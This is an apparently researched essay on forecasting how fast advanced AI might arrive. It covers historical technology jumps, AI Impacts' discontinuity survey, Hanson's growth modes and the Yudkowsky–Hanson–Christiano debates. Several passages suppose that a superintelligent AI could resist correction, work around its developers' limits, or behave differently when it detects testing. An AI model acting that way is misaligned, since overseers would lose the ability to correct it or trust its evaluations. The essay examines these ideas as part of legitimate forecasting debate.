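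The third expert is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In Yudkowsky's version, Rutherford said in 1933 that getting net energy from atomic fission was "moonshine". He can't have meant fission, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Newspapers reported that he was talking about transforming atoms by bombarding them with particles, which used far more energy than it released. He was right about that method but wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one. This story suits Yudkowsky's purpose best, because he thinks AI researchers make the same mistake when they judge the future by how hard their work is with today's tools.

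Yudkowsky also argues that people usually say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether success is two years away or fifty. He adds that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, while most people who give opinions know much less. He describes asking a panel of eminent AI researchers to name the least impressive feat they were sure nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, one said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that takes common sense to interpret. Scores soon rose to about 70 per cent. The forecast seems to have held for the two years, since the best results were still near 70 per cent in early 2019, but programs passed 90 per cent later that year.

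He also cites a survey in which AI researchers gave full automation an even chance of arriving within 121 years when asked about occupations, but within 44 years when asked about tasks. The answers depended so much on the wording that they can't reflect much knowledge of when it will happen.

A commenter on the essay showed that an honest forecaster would look just as foolish. If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that succeeds. If breakthroughs arrive like this, the last forecast before each one will always be far too long, however good the forecaster's judgement. Forecasters can still avoid being confident in such estimates. The chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent, even though the average wait is twenty.

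The histories of fission and flight are a good reason to doubt confident claims that powerful AI is decades away. They are little evidence of how suddenly it would arrive, because progress can be gradual for the people making it and still surprise everyone else. The Wrights, for example, improved their gliders and propellers step by step.

### The forecasts nobody repeats

People remember Wilbur's remark because he went on to fly. If he had given up, nobody would have asked him to speak in Paris. Hardly anyone quotes the hundreds of other inventors who thought their goals were fifty years away and were right or too optimistic.

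If experts call 200 technologies distant and ten of them arrive within five years, the experts' error rate is 5 per cent. A writer who collects five of those ten cases has five true stories in which the experts were wrong. The stories show that experts often called a breakthrough distant when it was near, but a reader deciding whether to believe such a forecast needs to know how often it is wrong. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this objection, writing that "fifty years" doesn't mean two years, and that people also said "fifty years" sixty years before a breakthrough.

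AI forecasts have also been wrong in the other direction, by expecting progress too soon. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. A reader in MetaFilter's 2017 discussion of the essay complained that AI had been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Errors in both directions are a reason to give a wide range of dates, but not to favour an early one.

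Critics raise a similar problem with predictions of disaster. *Will AI Kill Us All?*, in The American Conservative, attributes its author's scepticism about AI to having lived through warnings about nuclear war, nuclear winter and climate change, though that scepticism has weakened. A list of catastrophes that experts correctly predicted and people ignored would leave out the predicted catastrophes that never happened. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that one failed prediction doesn't show that every prediction will fail.

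Alexander is right, and extinction is a special case because nobody could ever look back on a correct forecast of it. Every past forecast of human extinction that anyone can examine must therefore have failed, whether the risk was large or small. The same observer selection effect weakens the evidence from human evolution. Forecasts of lesser disasters don't have this problem. If predictions of nuclear accidents or pandemics had nearly always been wrong, that would be a fair reason to discount similar warnings, but someone would first have to count how many were wrong.

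### Reactor accidents and lost spacecraft

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue from engineering failures, including those of space probes and nuclear reactors, that humanity gets only one chance to align superintelligence. Workers Power, a British socialist group, quotes this passage in its review of the book, *If Anybody Builds It, Everybody Dies*.

Engineers can test every part of a space probe on the ground, but nobody can repair it once it has left. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported thrust in pounds of force and another's treated the figures as newtons, an error of a factor of about 4.4. On Earth, someone could have fixed the mistake in an afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI would be similarly out of reach once it could resist correction.

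Chernobyl illustrates how quickly a process can escape control. EarthDate's *Chernobyl Destined for Disaster* explains that operators began a safety test in April 1986 with important safety systems switched off. In that type of reactor, boiling the cooling water into steam raised the multiplication factor, *k*, which produced more heat and therefore more steam. The reaction changed its own *k*, and in this respect Chernobyl resembles self-improving AI more closely than Fermi's pile does.

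AI may be harder to control than nuclear fission or powered flight. As Yudkowsky noted in 2013, uranium bricks don't try to push a control rod back out, while an AI with goals of its own might work around the limits its developers set. Expert knowledge can also have gaps. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, which the United States tested in 1954, thought one of the two kinds of lithium in it was inert. It wasn't, and the explosion was about three times as powerful as they expected.

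The nuclear industry's account of Chernobyl is much more reassuring. According to World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, the reactor's design was unique, the accident had little relevance to reactors outside the Eastern Bloc, and it led to major changes in safety culture. The association represents nuclear companies and has an interest in saying so, but engineers did learn from the disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people couldn't learn this way after a superintelligent AI had escaped control. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that there is no second try, and reactor accidents can't support that premise because people were able to try again after every one.

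Reviewers of the book make related complaints. Collier's *More Was Possible* finds it full of examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* objects that it skips over why safeguards would inevitably fail. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* disputes the idea that people can safely run only what they understand, arguing that farmers grew food for thousands of years without knowing any biochemistry and that complex systems can correct themselves. This is a fair reply to a general rule about understanding, but farmers could survive a bad harvest and try again, and it is disputed whether people could do the same after a failure with superintelligent AI.

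The disasters are also a selected sample. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, but the other half worked, many of them on a team's first attempt. That failure rate would be appalling odds for the survival of humanity, but it can't justify near-certainty that an attempt to align a superintelligence would fail. That conclusion requires the further claim that alignment is much harder than landing on Mars, and space probes are no evidence for it.

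Chicago Pile-1 worked the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares credit Fermi's theory, and say that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. But the theory was so good partly because his team had built and measured a long series of smaller piles, none of which could sustain a reaction. Christiano hopes to learn about alignment from weaker AI systems in the same way. Fermi's small piles were reliable guides because neutrons behave the same in a small pile as in a large one, whether or not anyone is measuring them. AI systems may behave differently when they are more capable, or when they can tell that they are being tested.

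## A survey of sudden jumps in past technology

The stories about Fermi and the Wright brothers concern inventions that people already remember as sudden, so they can't show how common such events are. Finding that out requires counting them across the history of many technologies, which AI Impacts spent several years doing. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs.

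### How the researchers measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved suddenly. They took these one at a time and looked for a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton that one worker could clean in a day. For each new record, they measured the jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, less the years that had actually passed. On a straight-line trend,

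jump = (new record − old record)/*r* − *t*

where *r* is the average gain per year up to the old record and *t* is the number of years between the two records. On an exponential trend, ln(new record/old record) replaces the difference, and *r* is the growth rate.

*Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses suspension bridges as an example of a sudden jump. Between 1826 and 1929, the longest span grew from 176 to 564 metres, or 3.8 metres a year. In 1931, the George Washington Bridge in New York beat the record by more than 500 metres. That gain would have taken about 132 years at the old rate but took two, which put the record about 130 years ahead of the trend.

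In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, jumps of 10 to 100 years are "moderate" and longer ones are "large". A researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and called it "robust" if it did. By the formula for jump size, the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years early, because the record for the tallest structure had hardly risen in the four thousand years since the Egyptian pyramids. But the pyramids had raised the record sharply within a century, so it followed no clear trend, and the tower isn't among the large, robust jumps.

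*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes 63 events that produced a jump of ten years or more on at least one measure. In 48 of them, the earlier trend was too unclear for the jump to be remarkable. Of the other 15, five produced robust jumps of moderate size and ten produced large, robust ones.

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
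| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| The Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
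| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Grace writes that the data behind these figures contain errors, though she would be surprised if correcting them added or removed more than three events. For instance, she gives the altitude record before the Paris Gun as about a mile, but the investigation's own table lists a balloon at 7,280 metres in 1803.

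### Where the jumps came from

The causes of several events on the list reveal little about technology. The *Great Eastern* existed largely because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel wanted to build it. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris in the First World War, was inaccurate and carried a small payload. A gun that could fire so high may have been feasible for some time before anyone had a use for it. Three other cases are more informative.

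Before nuclear weapons, chemists took about a thousand years to raise the power of explosives from roughly half that of an equal weight of TNT to about twice. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki, had about 4,500 times the power of its weight in TNT. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years, the increase from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and estimates about 7,000 years.

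To explain the size of the jump to nuclear weapons, AI Impacts points to the huge gap between the energy in chemical reactions and the energy in nuclear ones. Nuclear chain reactions also have a threshold, but AI Impacts doubts that this explains the jump's size. Timing mattered too. People usually know about a technology before it is worth building, and start on it when it is barely worthwhile. But according to AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that it could, so the bomb was probably worth building before anyone knew it was possible.

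Early atomic bombs show no sign of a sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 prices, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. Each additional early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 counting its share of the whole Manhattan Project. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the cost of the rest of a conventional bomb. The jump in power per weight still mattered, because an aeroplane can lift only so much, and after 1945 a single one could destroy a city.

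The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic produced a jump in a different way. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships, but it couldn't fly far enough. In 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing in a modified bomber, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The speed and range of aeroplanes had both improved gradually, but neither affected the record for crossing the ocean until the range passed about 1,600 miles.

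A ballistic missile flies unpowered for most of its journey, so its range determines its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees covers a distance *R* at an average ground speed of √(*gR*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, this speed is about 6,900 knots. The fastest aircraft in AI Impacts' series flew at 288 knots in 1945, so the first missile to cross an ocean was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin, unless aeroplanes had reached similar speeds first. Grace points out that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this. Ngo thought AI might follow the same pattern, with a skill suddenly becoming valuable once others are in place.

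A discovery in basic science caused a sudden jump in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. From 1911 to 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. Physicists took the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin. Then researchers tried ceramics containing copper and oxygen. The first reached 35 kelvin, close to the trend, but another reached 93 kelvin the following year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts that jump at about 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, after subtracting the year it took.

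### What the rates mean

AI Impacts calculated the yearly chance of a large, robust jump for each trend, and the average was 0.1 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one such jump in a trend over thirty years is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only 0.02 per cent, because a few trends include thousands of years of early history with very poor data.

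Yet large, robust jumps supplied 14 per cent of the total progress in an average trend. The two figures are compatible because each jump is so large. Suppose a measure rises for 700 years, by 114 units in one year and by 1 unit in each of the others. A year picked at random has a 0.14 per cent chance of being the year of the jump. A level picked at random from the measure's range has a 14 per cent chance of falling inside the jump, because the jump supplies 114 of the 813 units.

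The yearly rate is therefore the right measure of how likely a jump is next year, while the share of progress is the right measure of how likely AI is to pass a particular level, such as that of a good human researcher, in the middle of a jump. The second chance is one in seven, which is too high to ignore.

AI Impacts also found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 per cent. This is at best an upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed discontinuous. They searched for images of abrupt graphs, and Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. If trends with such a jump were ten times as likely as others to get into the survey, the true share would be about 4 per cent. However, the survey may also have missed some jumps, because the researchers examined some trends only over short periods.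 The choice of cases probably also inflates the yearly rate and the share of progress, which come from the same trends.

Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, which is close to a replication. He looked at 50 technologies that he considered a roughly random selection and found big jumps in 4 to 12 of them, or 8 to 24 per cent. For technologies that ever have such a jump, he put the chance at about 1 per cent a year. Multiplying the two gives 0.08 to 0.24 per cent a year for a technology picked at random, which is close to AI Impacts' figure. The agreement is encouraging but loose, because Sempere used a different standard for what counts as a jump. He included radar, for example, even though engineers improved it in several steps during the Second World War.

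### Choosing the curve and the measure

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of the world's largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships for comparison. If the size of those warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend.

However, the warships grew faster and faster, and a hyperbola fits them better than an exponential curve. On a hyperbola, size is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current date and *T* is the date at which the curve becomes infinite. If *T* was 1870, there were 12 years left in 1858, and a ship five times as large was due when 2.4 years were left, or 9.6 years later. No ship in 1858, however large, could have been more than 12 years early. AI Impacts' own figure is 11 or 13 years, depending on how it measures size.

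The hyperbola fits the past better, but it would have been a terrible forecast because it implied infinitely large ships in the late 1860s. Nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* attributes the jump to both new technology and poor financial decisions. The owners apparently never filled the ship's holds, and it lost money for years.

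The size of a jump can depend as much on the measure used as on the choice of curve. In *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere compared ships by length and put the *Great Eastern* only about 40 years ahead. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was much faster than a ship, which took nine days, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. AI Impacts found no jump in a broader measure of telecommunications, the amount of information a system can carry multiplied by the distance.

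The measures that jump follow a pattern. AI Impacts separated features, such as a ship's size, from measures of performance, which are closer to what people want from a technology. The table includes large jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Trends with a large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product | 16 | 11 |
| Technical feature | 8 | 3 |
| Performance of a product | 6 | 0 |
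| Other | 8 | 1 |

A possible explanation, from AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most and usually find plenty of small ones. Christiano expects AI to progress smoothly for the same reason.

The table supports him, but only weakly. If performance measures were as likely to have a large jump as the other 32 trends, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that none of the six had one. That calculation treats the trends as independent, though, and several come from the same area of technology. Features are also easier to measure than performance, so the researchers may have been better at finding jumps in them.

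Critics object that a jump can be made to disappear by choosing the right measure and period. One reader complained that AI Impacts had done this to the atomic bomb by looking at its cost, when the important fact was that fission releases about a million times as much energy per unit of weight as chemical explosives. Physicists could have learned this by comparing the mass of uranium with the mass of its fragments, but not from any trend in conventional explosives. A commenter on *a prior for technological discontinuities* asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs.

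The complaint about the bomb is unfair to AI Impacts, which reported the bomb as a 7,000-year jump and also gave the costs. AI Impacts also tried to exclude measures that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, which could create jumps as easily as other measures hide them. But the general objection holds against anyone who says afterward that progress was continuous in some respect. Such a claim is nearly always true, and it is useful for forecasting only if someone names the measure beforehand.

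### AI's own record and faster growth after a jump

Two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither has a jump of ten years or more. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to deep learning, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two earlier years of results. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace singles out a point in 2008 that was only four years ahead of the trend.

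This is less reassuring than it sounds, partly because it covers only two trends. Measuring jumps in years of past progress also makes large ones almost impossible in a fast-moving field. If the best program mislabels 25 per cent of images and the error rate has been falling by 2.5 percentage points a year, a program that made no mistakes would be only ten years ahead on a straight line. A reader of Grace's post suggested measuring jumps against the general pace of technology instead, and suspected that AlexNet would then count as a jump.

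The rate of progress after a jump may matter more for AI than the jump itself. Grace found a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Superconducting temperatures rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the change and by 5.7 a year after it. The air speed record rose by 16 miles an hour a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke it, and by 129 a year after that. If the relationship is real, a sudden advance in AI would be a warning of faster progress to come.

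Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and some of it may result from the method. The researchers did not start a new trend until a faster rate had lasted for several data points. For example, a record might rise by 0.4 units a year and then begin to rise smoothly by 6 units a year. If the next data point came three years later, the gain of 18 units would equal 45 years of progress at the old rate. The researchers would subtract the three years that had passed and record a jump of 42 years, even though the rise was smooth. When data are sparse, a jump can be hard to distinguish from a change of pace.

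Rick Korzekwa, one of the project's researchers, later looked for other regularities. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, describes four:

- The first version of a technology is nearly always of little practical use. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship, and Alcock and Brown crash-landed in Ireland.
- Progress then speeds up. The most intense artificial light doubled in brightness about every ten years between 1800 and 1945, but about every six months in the fifteen years after the invention of the laser.
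- Lesser-known advances usually come shortly before the famous one. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had already made extremely bright flashes with explosives nearly twenty years before the laser.
- Experts disagree about what will work until somebody does it. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed.

Korzekwa presents these as impressions and gives even odds that at least one is mostly wrong. He also names exceptions, such as computer hardware, which kept improving at a steady pace through several changes in the underlying technology.

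If AI follows the first pattern, a dangerous new ability should first appear in a weak form, which would give people some warning. The warning might be short, because the second pattern implies rapid improvement soon afterwards. The clearest exception to the first pattern is the atomic bomb. Its designers had scarce materials and a wartime deadline, so they solved the practical problems before testing anything, and the first device was already a usable weapon. Korzekwa thinks a multi-billion-dollar government project could produce the same result in AI.

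### What the survey implies about AI

AI Impacts has used the rarity of jumps to test reasons for expecting one in AI. If a feature of AI would cause a jump, other technologies with the same feature should have jumped too. For example, some people expect a jump because a developer can run thousands of copies of an AI system as soon as the first one works. But all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers without transforming anything, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

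AI Impacts treats an argument about uneven skills in the same way. A self-driving car has to be adequate at everything before anyone will let it drive alone, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Cyclists would then suddenly become much safer. AI Impacts replies that new technologies replace old ones all the time, so if this caused large jumps, they would be common. It also argues that people can work alongside an incomplete machine, a point Ngo conceded to Christiano.

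The reply about working alongside people is persuasive, but the appeal to rarity looks weaker now that the survey's results are in. The page that makes that appeal mentions only about five verified jumps, but Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps had turned out to be more common than she previously thought, though still not that common. Anyone who expects a jump in AI can also cite the first transatlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile, which arose in much the way the argument for a jump describes. In each case, a machine that had been inadequate in one respect became adequate, and by then it was far ahead in another.

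Ngo expected Christiano to say that overlooked ideas have rarely caused jumps in other technologies, and the survey mostly supports this. Only the atomic bomb and the new superconductors came directly from a surprise in basic science. Grace guesses that the twentieth century had around seventy discoveries of similar importance, though the researchers did not check most of them for jumps. People who share Yudkowsky's view can answer that the bomb is still the most worrying precedent, because governments discovered a very valuable possibility late and immediately spent a fortune on it.

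How much weight these findings deserve depends on whether AI resembles the technologies in the survey. A reader of Korzekwa's essay objected that his examples came mostly from candidates for sudden progress, and that computers, guns and mobile phones developed differently. The reader also thought AI might be more like ships and buildings, where most advances are larger versions of what already exists. Korzekwa largely accepted the first point. His patterns depend on a technology having a recognisable first version, and he thought there might never be a clear first version of an AI that transforms the world.

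## Choosing which part of history to compare AI with

AI Impacts compares AI with single technologies, such as ships and explosives. Hanson compares it with the growth of the whole human economy since the Stone Age. He thinks AI could change the pace of growth as much as farming and industry did.

### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits curves to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, these are really estimates of population, because people lived near subsistence and extra output mostly supported more people. Hanson describes this history as a few "growth modes", long periods in which output doubles at regular intervals. He gave rounded figures ten years later in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an article in IEEE Spectrum.

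| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast |

Each change of mode took less time than a single doubling had taken under the previous mode. Output doubled about nine times under foraging and seven times under farming. By 2008 it had doubled ten times under industry, so Hanson thought another change might be overdue.

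If growth sped up by 60 to 250 times again, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson's article gives a week to a month, which is closer to the model he prefers in his 1998 paper. In that model, the industrial mode hasn't fully taken over yet, and its doubling time is 6.3 years. Speed-ups like the earlier ones then give a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. His other model allows a doubling time anywhere from 0.05 to 4 years, and it fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of model.

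Hanson expected AI to start the next mode because labour is the scarcest resource in the economy. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a machine that did human mental work could speed up the whole economy, while an invention that improved only farming or energy could not. Factories can also make machines much faster than people can raise and educate children. He expected the first such machines to be emulations, computer copies of scanned human brains, but his forecast requires only machines about as capable as people at most important mental tasks.

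Hanson forecasts an extremely fast transition, although he has a reputation as a gradualist. If the next change goes like the Industrial Revolution, he expects output to be doubling every year within three years of the first clear sign. If the growth rate rises by a constant percentage each month during those three years, output grows by roughly 60 to 80 per cent in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires output to double in those four years, so Hanson's transition would count as fast. Hanson differs from Yudkowsky mainly in expecting the whole economy to speed up together, without one project leaving everyone else behind.

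Christiano reads the same history as a single acceleration. In *Hyperbolic growth* he lists how long each doubling of output has taken since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* writes this kind of growth as

*g* = *sy*ᴮ

where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is output, and *s* and *B* are constants. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is above 0, growth keeps accelerating and output becomes infinite after 1/(*Bg*) years, where *g* is today's rate. The commenter estimates *B* at about 0.55 for the period since 10,000 BC. With growth at 2.8 per cent a year, infinity would be about 65 years away. Nobody takes that literally, but a curve like this predicts much faster growth without any new mode.

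Recent history is evidence against treating economic growth as a single accelerating curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend, whereas a steady growth mode, with the economy doubling every 15 years, predicts no acceleration. The older data can't settle much, since the figures for foragers and early farmers are pretty poor, as Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model*. A commenter points out that hardly anyone, including Hanson, has systematically tested how well these models fit the data.

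### Small gains from many people

Hanson expects the gains to be widely shared because he thinks innovation consists mostly of small improvements, made by the people who build and use a thing rather than by research laboratories. A tractor, for example, has thousands of parts, so even a large improvement to one of them makes the whole tractor only slightly better. The world economy has more parts and users than anything else, so he expects it to improve most smoothly.

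In his published debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed that a team could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those of the later web. Hanson argued that if self-improving tools could ever let a small group get far ahead of everyone else, they would have done so for Engelbart's team. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because tools also need thousands of small ones from a large community.

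Yudkowsky thought Engelbart failed because his tools fed back too weakly into the team's own abilities. A mouse saves an engineer some time but doesn't change the engineer's brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the program it thinks with. Engelbart's team is therefore good evidence about tools that people use, but much weaker evidence about AI.

Hanson also compared how far the winners of past transitions pulled ahead. The form of life we belong to seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth. Farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which he attributed mainly to information leaking between groups. He saw a less than 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be above 10 per cent.

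### The 2008 dispute over method

Yudkowsky had called comparisons like Hanson's "surface" analogies. Hanson answered in a post called *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that whether a comparison is deep or shallow depends on its purpose. An abstraction keeps the details of a thing that matter for a purpose and leaves out others. Length and head weight matter for working out how hard a hammer strikes, while colour and texture matter for deciding whether it would look good on a wall, so comparing the hammer with a mask makes sense only for the second purpose.

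Hanson relies on concepts from the study of economic growth to think about AI because thousands of researchers have spent decades testing them on other cases. He later advised testing new concepts on familiar subjects, where evidence is plentiful, before applying them to the distant future, since people can very easily invent a concept that makes sense of something nobody has seen.

Yudkowsky replied in *Whence Your Abstractions?* that the choice of concept can settle the conclusion in advance. Once someone puts human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category called "singularity", there is little left to argue about. He wanted Hanson to give a causal reason for grouping them.

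Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with the death of Socrates. One person predicts that hemlock will kill Socrates because it killed everyone else who drank it. Another knows how the poison acts on the connection between nerves and muscles, and could make the prediction even if nobody had ever drunk hemlock. Yudkowsky thinks people have to reason about AI in the second way. He accepts that past results are the best guide to familiar kinds of project, where planners are usually too optimistic. When the causes themselves change, he prefers to reason about them and accept rough conclusions without numbers, such as "things should speed up here".

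Yudkowsky uses the origin of life as an example of an event that no earlier trend could have predicted. On his account, for nine billion years a successful star did nothing to make later stars more like itself. Then a molecule began to copy itself with occasional errors, and some of the faulty copies were better at copying. The history of stars offered no precedent for this. An observer who understood atoms could perhaps have worked out what copying with errors would lead to, though Yudkowsky doubts he would have managed it himself.

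Neither man could point to a record of success. Yudkowsky admitted that he struggled to think of a historical case in which a trend had conflicted with an argument about causes, so nobody could check which is usually right. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes stopped, Hanson gave that a probability of one quarter to one half.

### When the process behind a trend changes

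By 2013 Yudkowsky had found a better statement of his objection in economics, known as the Lucas critique. In the 1960s many economists believed that a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, because the two had moved in opposite directions. That pattern came from a period when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation. When it stopped doing so to reduce unemployment further, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the old relationship shifted. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a past pattern is a safe guide to a new policy only if the policy doesn't change whatever produced the pattern.

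Yudkowsky applies it to Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip has doubled every 18 months or so. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at a constant speed. Suppose the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. The first doubling would take 18 months, but the engineers would then think twice as fast and finish the next one in 9 months, and the one after that in 4.5. The total time for infinitely many doublings would be

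18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

Yudkowsky doesn't believe this result either, since chips would reach physical limits. He calls it just as naive as expecting a doubling every 18 months forever, and thinks progress would be much faster than the old trend. The inventor Ray Kurzweil once suggested to him that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the engineers got smarter. Yudkowsky asked why the difficulty should happen to rise just when AI took over the research.

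The critique shows that a trend is likely to change, but not how much. Suppose half of each 18-month cycle is spent waiting for factories and experiments, and faster thinking shortens only the other half. The doubling times are then 18 months, 13.5, 11.25 and so on, never falling below 9, so even engineers with infinitely fast minds would only double the original pace.

This criticism applies only partly to Hanson's forecast, because the forecast includes a change of process, from raising workers over twenty years to copying them. Yudkowsky objected that it includes only a larger number of minds and leaves out faster, larger and better-designed ones, all of which would push growth higher. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a formal model doesn't mean he thinks it negligible, since every model leaves out important things. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that these omissions all bias the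 answer in the same direction.

### Why each side keeps its own cases

People who follow these debates call them "reference class tennis". One side says AI will develop slowly because it is an economic transition like farming, and the other replies that it will develop quickly because it is an evolutionary step like the one from chimpanzees to humans. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines the two sides ending up arguing that AI will be slow because it sits in a hard case like a turtle, or fast because it is dangerous like a tiger. He lists Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and the Go program AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favourite examples, and chess engines, computers, ships and world output among Christiano's.

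Forecasters have good reason to use past cases. In psychological experiments, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they plan this year's trips in detail. But Christmas shopping is much the same every year, whereas people disagree about which past events AI resembles. Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, Hanson with farming and industry, and an online commenter with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which came true. Yudkowsky considers it a warning sign when everyone finds a different comparison obvious.

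There is no neutral way to choose between these classes, because the choice depends on which similarities matter, and the two sides disagree about that. Someone who thinks progress comes from many people exchanging ideas will look at economies, while someone who thinks it comes from the design of minds will look at brains, and each will find a history that fits their view.

Arguing about causes doesn't settle the disagreement by itself, since people disagree about causes too. Yudkowsky answers that people can at least break a causal claim into parts and check each part against evidence, whereas two people with different reference classes have nothing further to discuss. He also suggests that people needn't choose between historical cases. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating, while hominid brains improved without exponentially more time, and a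 good theory of how intelligence grows has to fit both facts. This is a sensible use of history, although nobody has yet produced such a theory.

Matthew Barnett objected to AI analogies in general in 2024, arguing that people mostly offer them without showing that the resemblance holds. His complaint is fair when an analogy is used to support a forecast, but not when it only explains an idea. And people can't give up comparisons altogether. As Hanson told Yudkowsky, everything is new to us at some point, and people always make sense of new things with concepts they learned from older ones.

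### Tests that both sides could accept

Even without a rule for choosing cases, people can ask how much a particular case supports a particular prediction. Work on analogical reasoning suggests some questions:

- Is whatever caused the outcome in the past also at work in AI development?
- How many independent cases are there?
- Would the same person have cited the case if it had turned out the other way?

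The table applies the questions about causes and numbers to the main precedents.

| Precedent | What people infer from it | Is the cause present in AI? | Independent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and chimpanzees | Sudden gains in ability | Disputed, because nobody is sure what the cause was | One |
| Human desires and genetic fitness | Unintended goals | Yes, when two goals earn the same score, but developers can change the training | One, plus experiments such as CoinRun |
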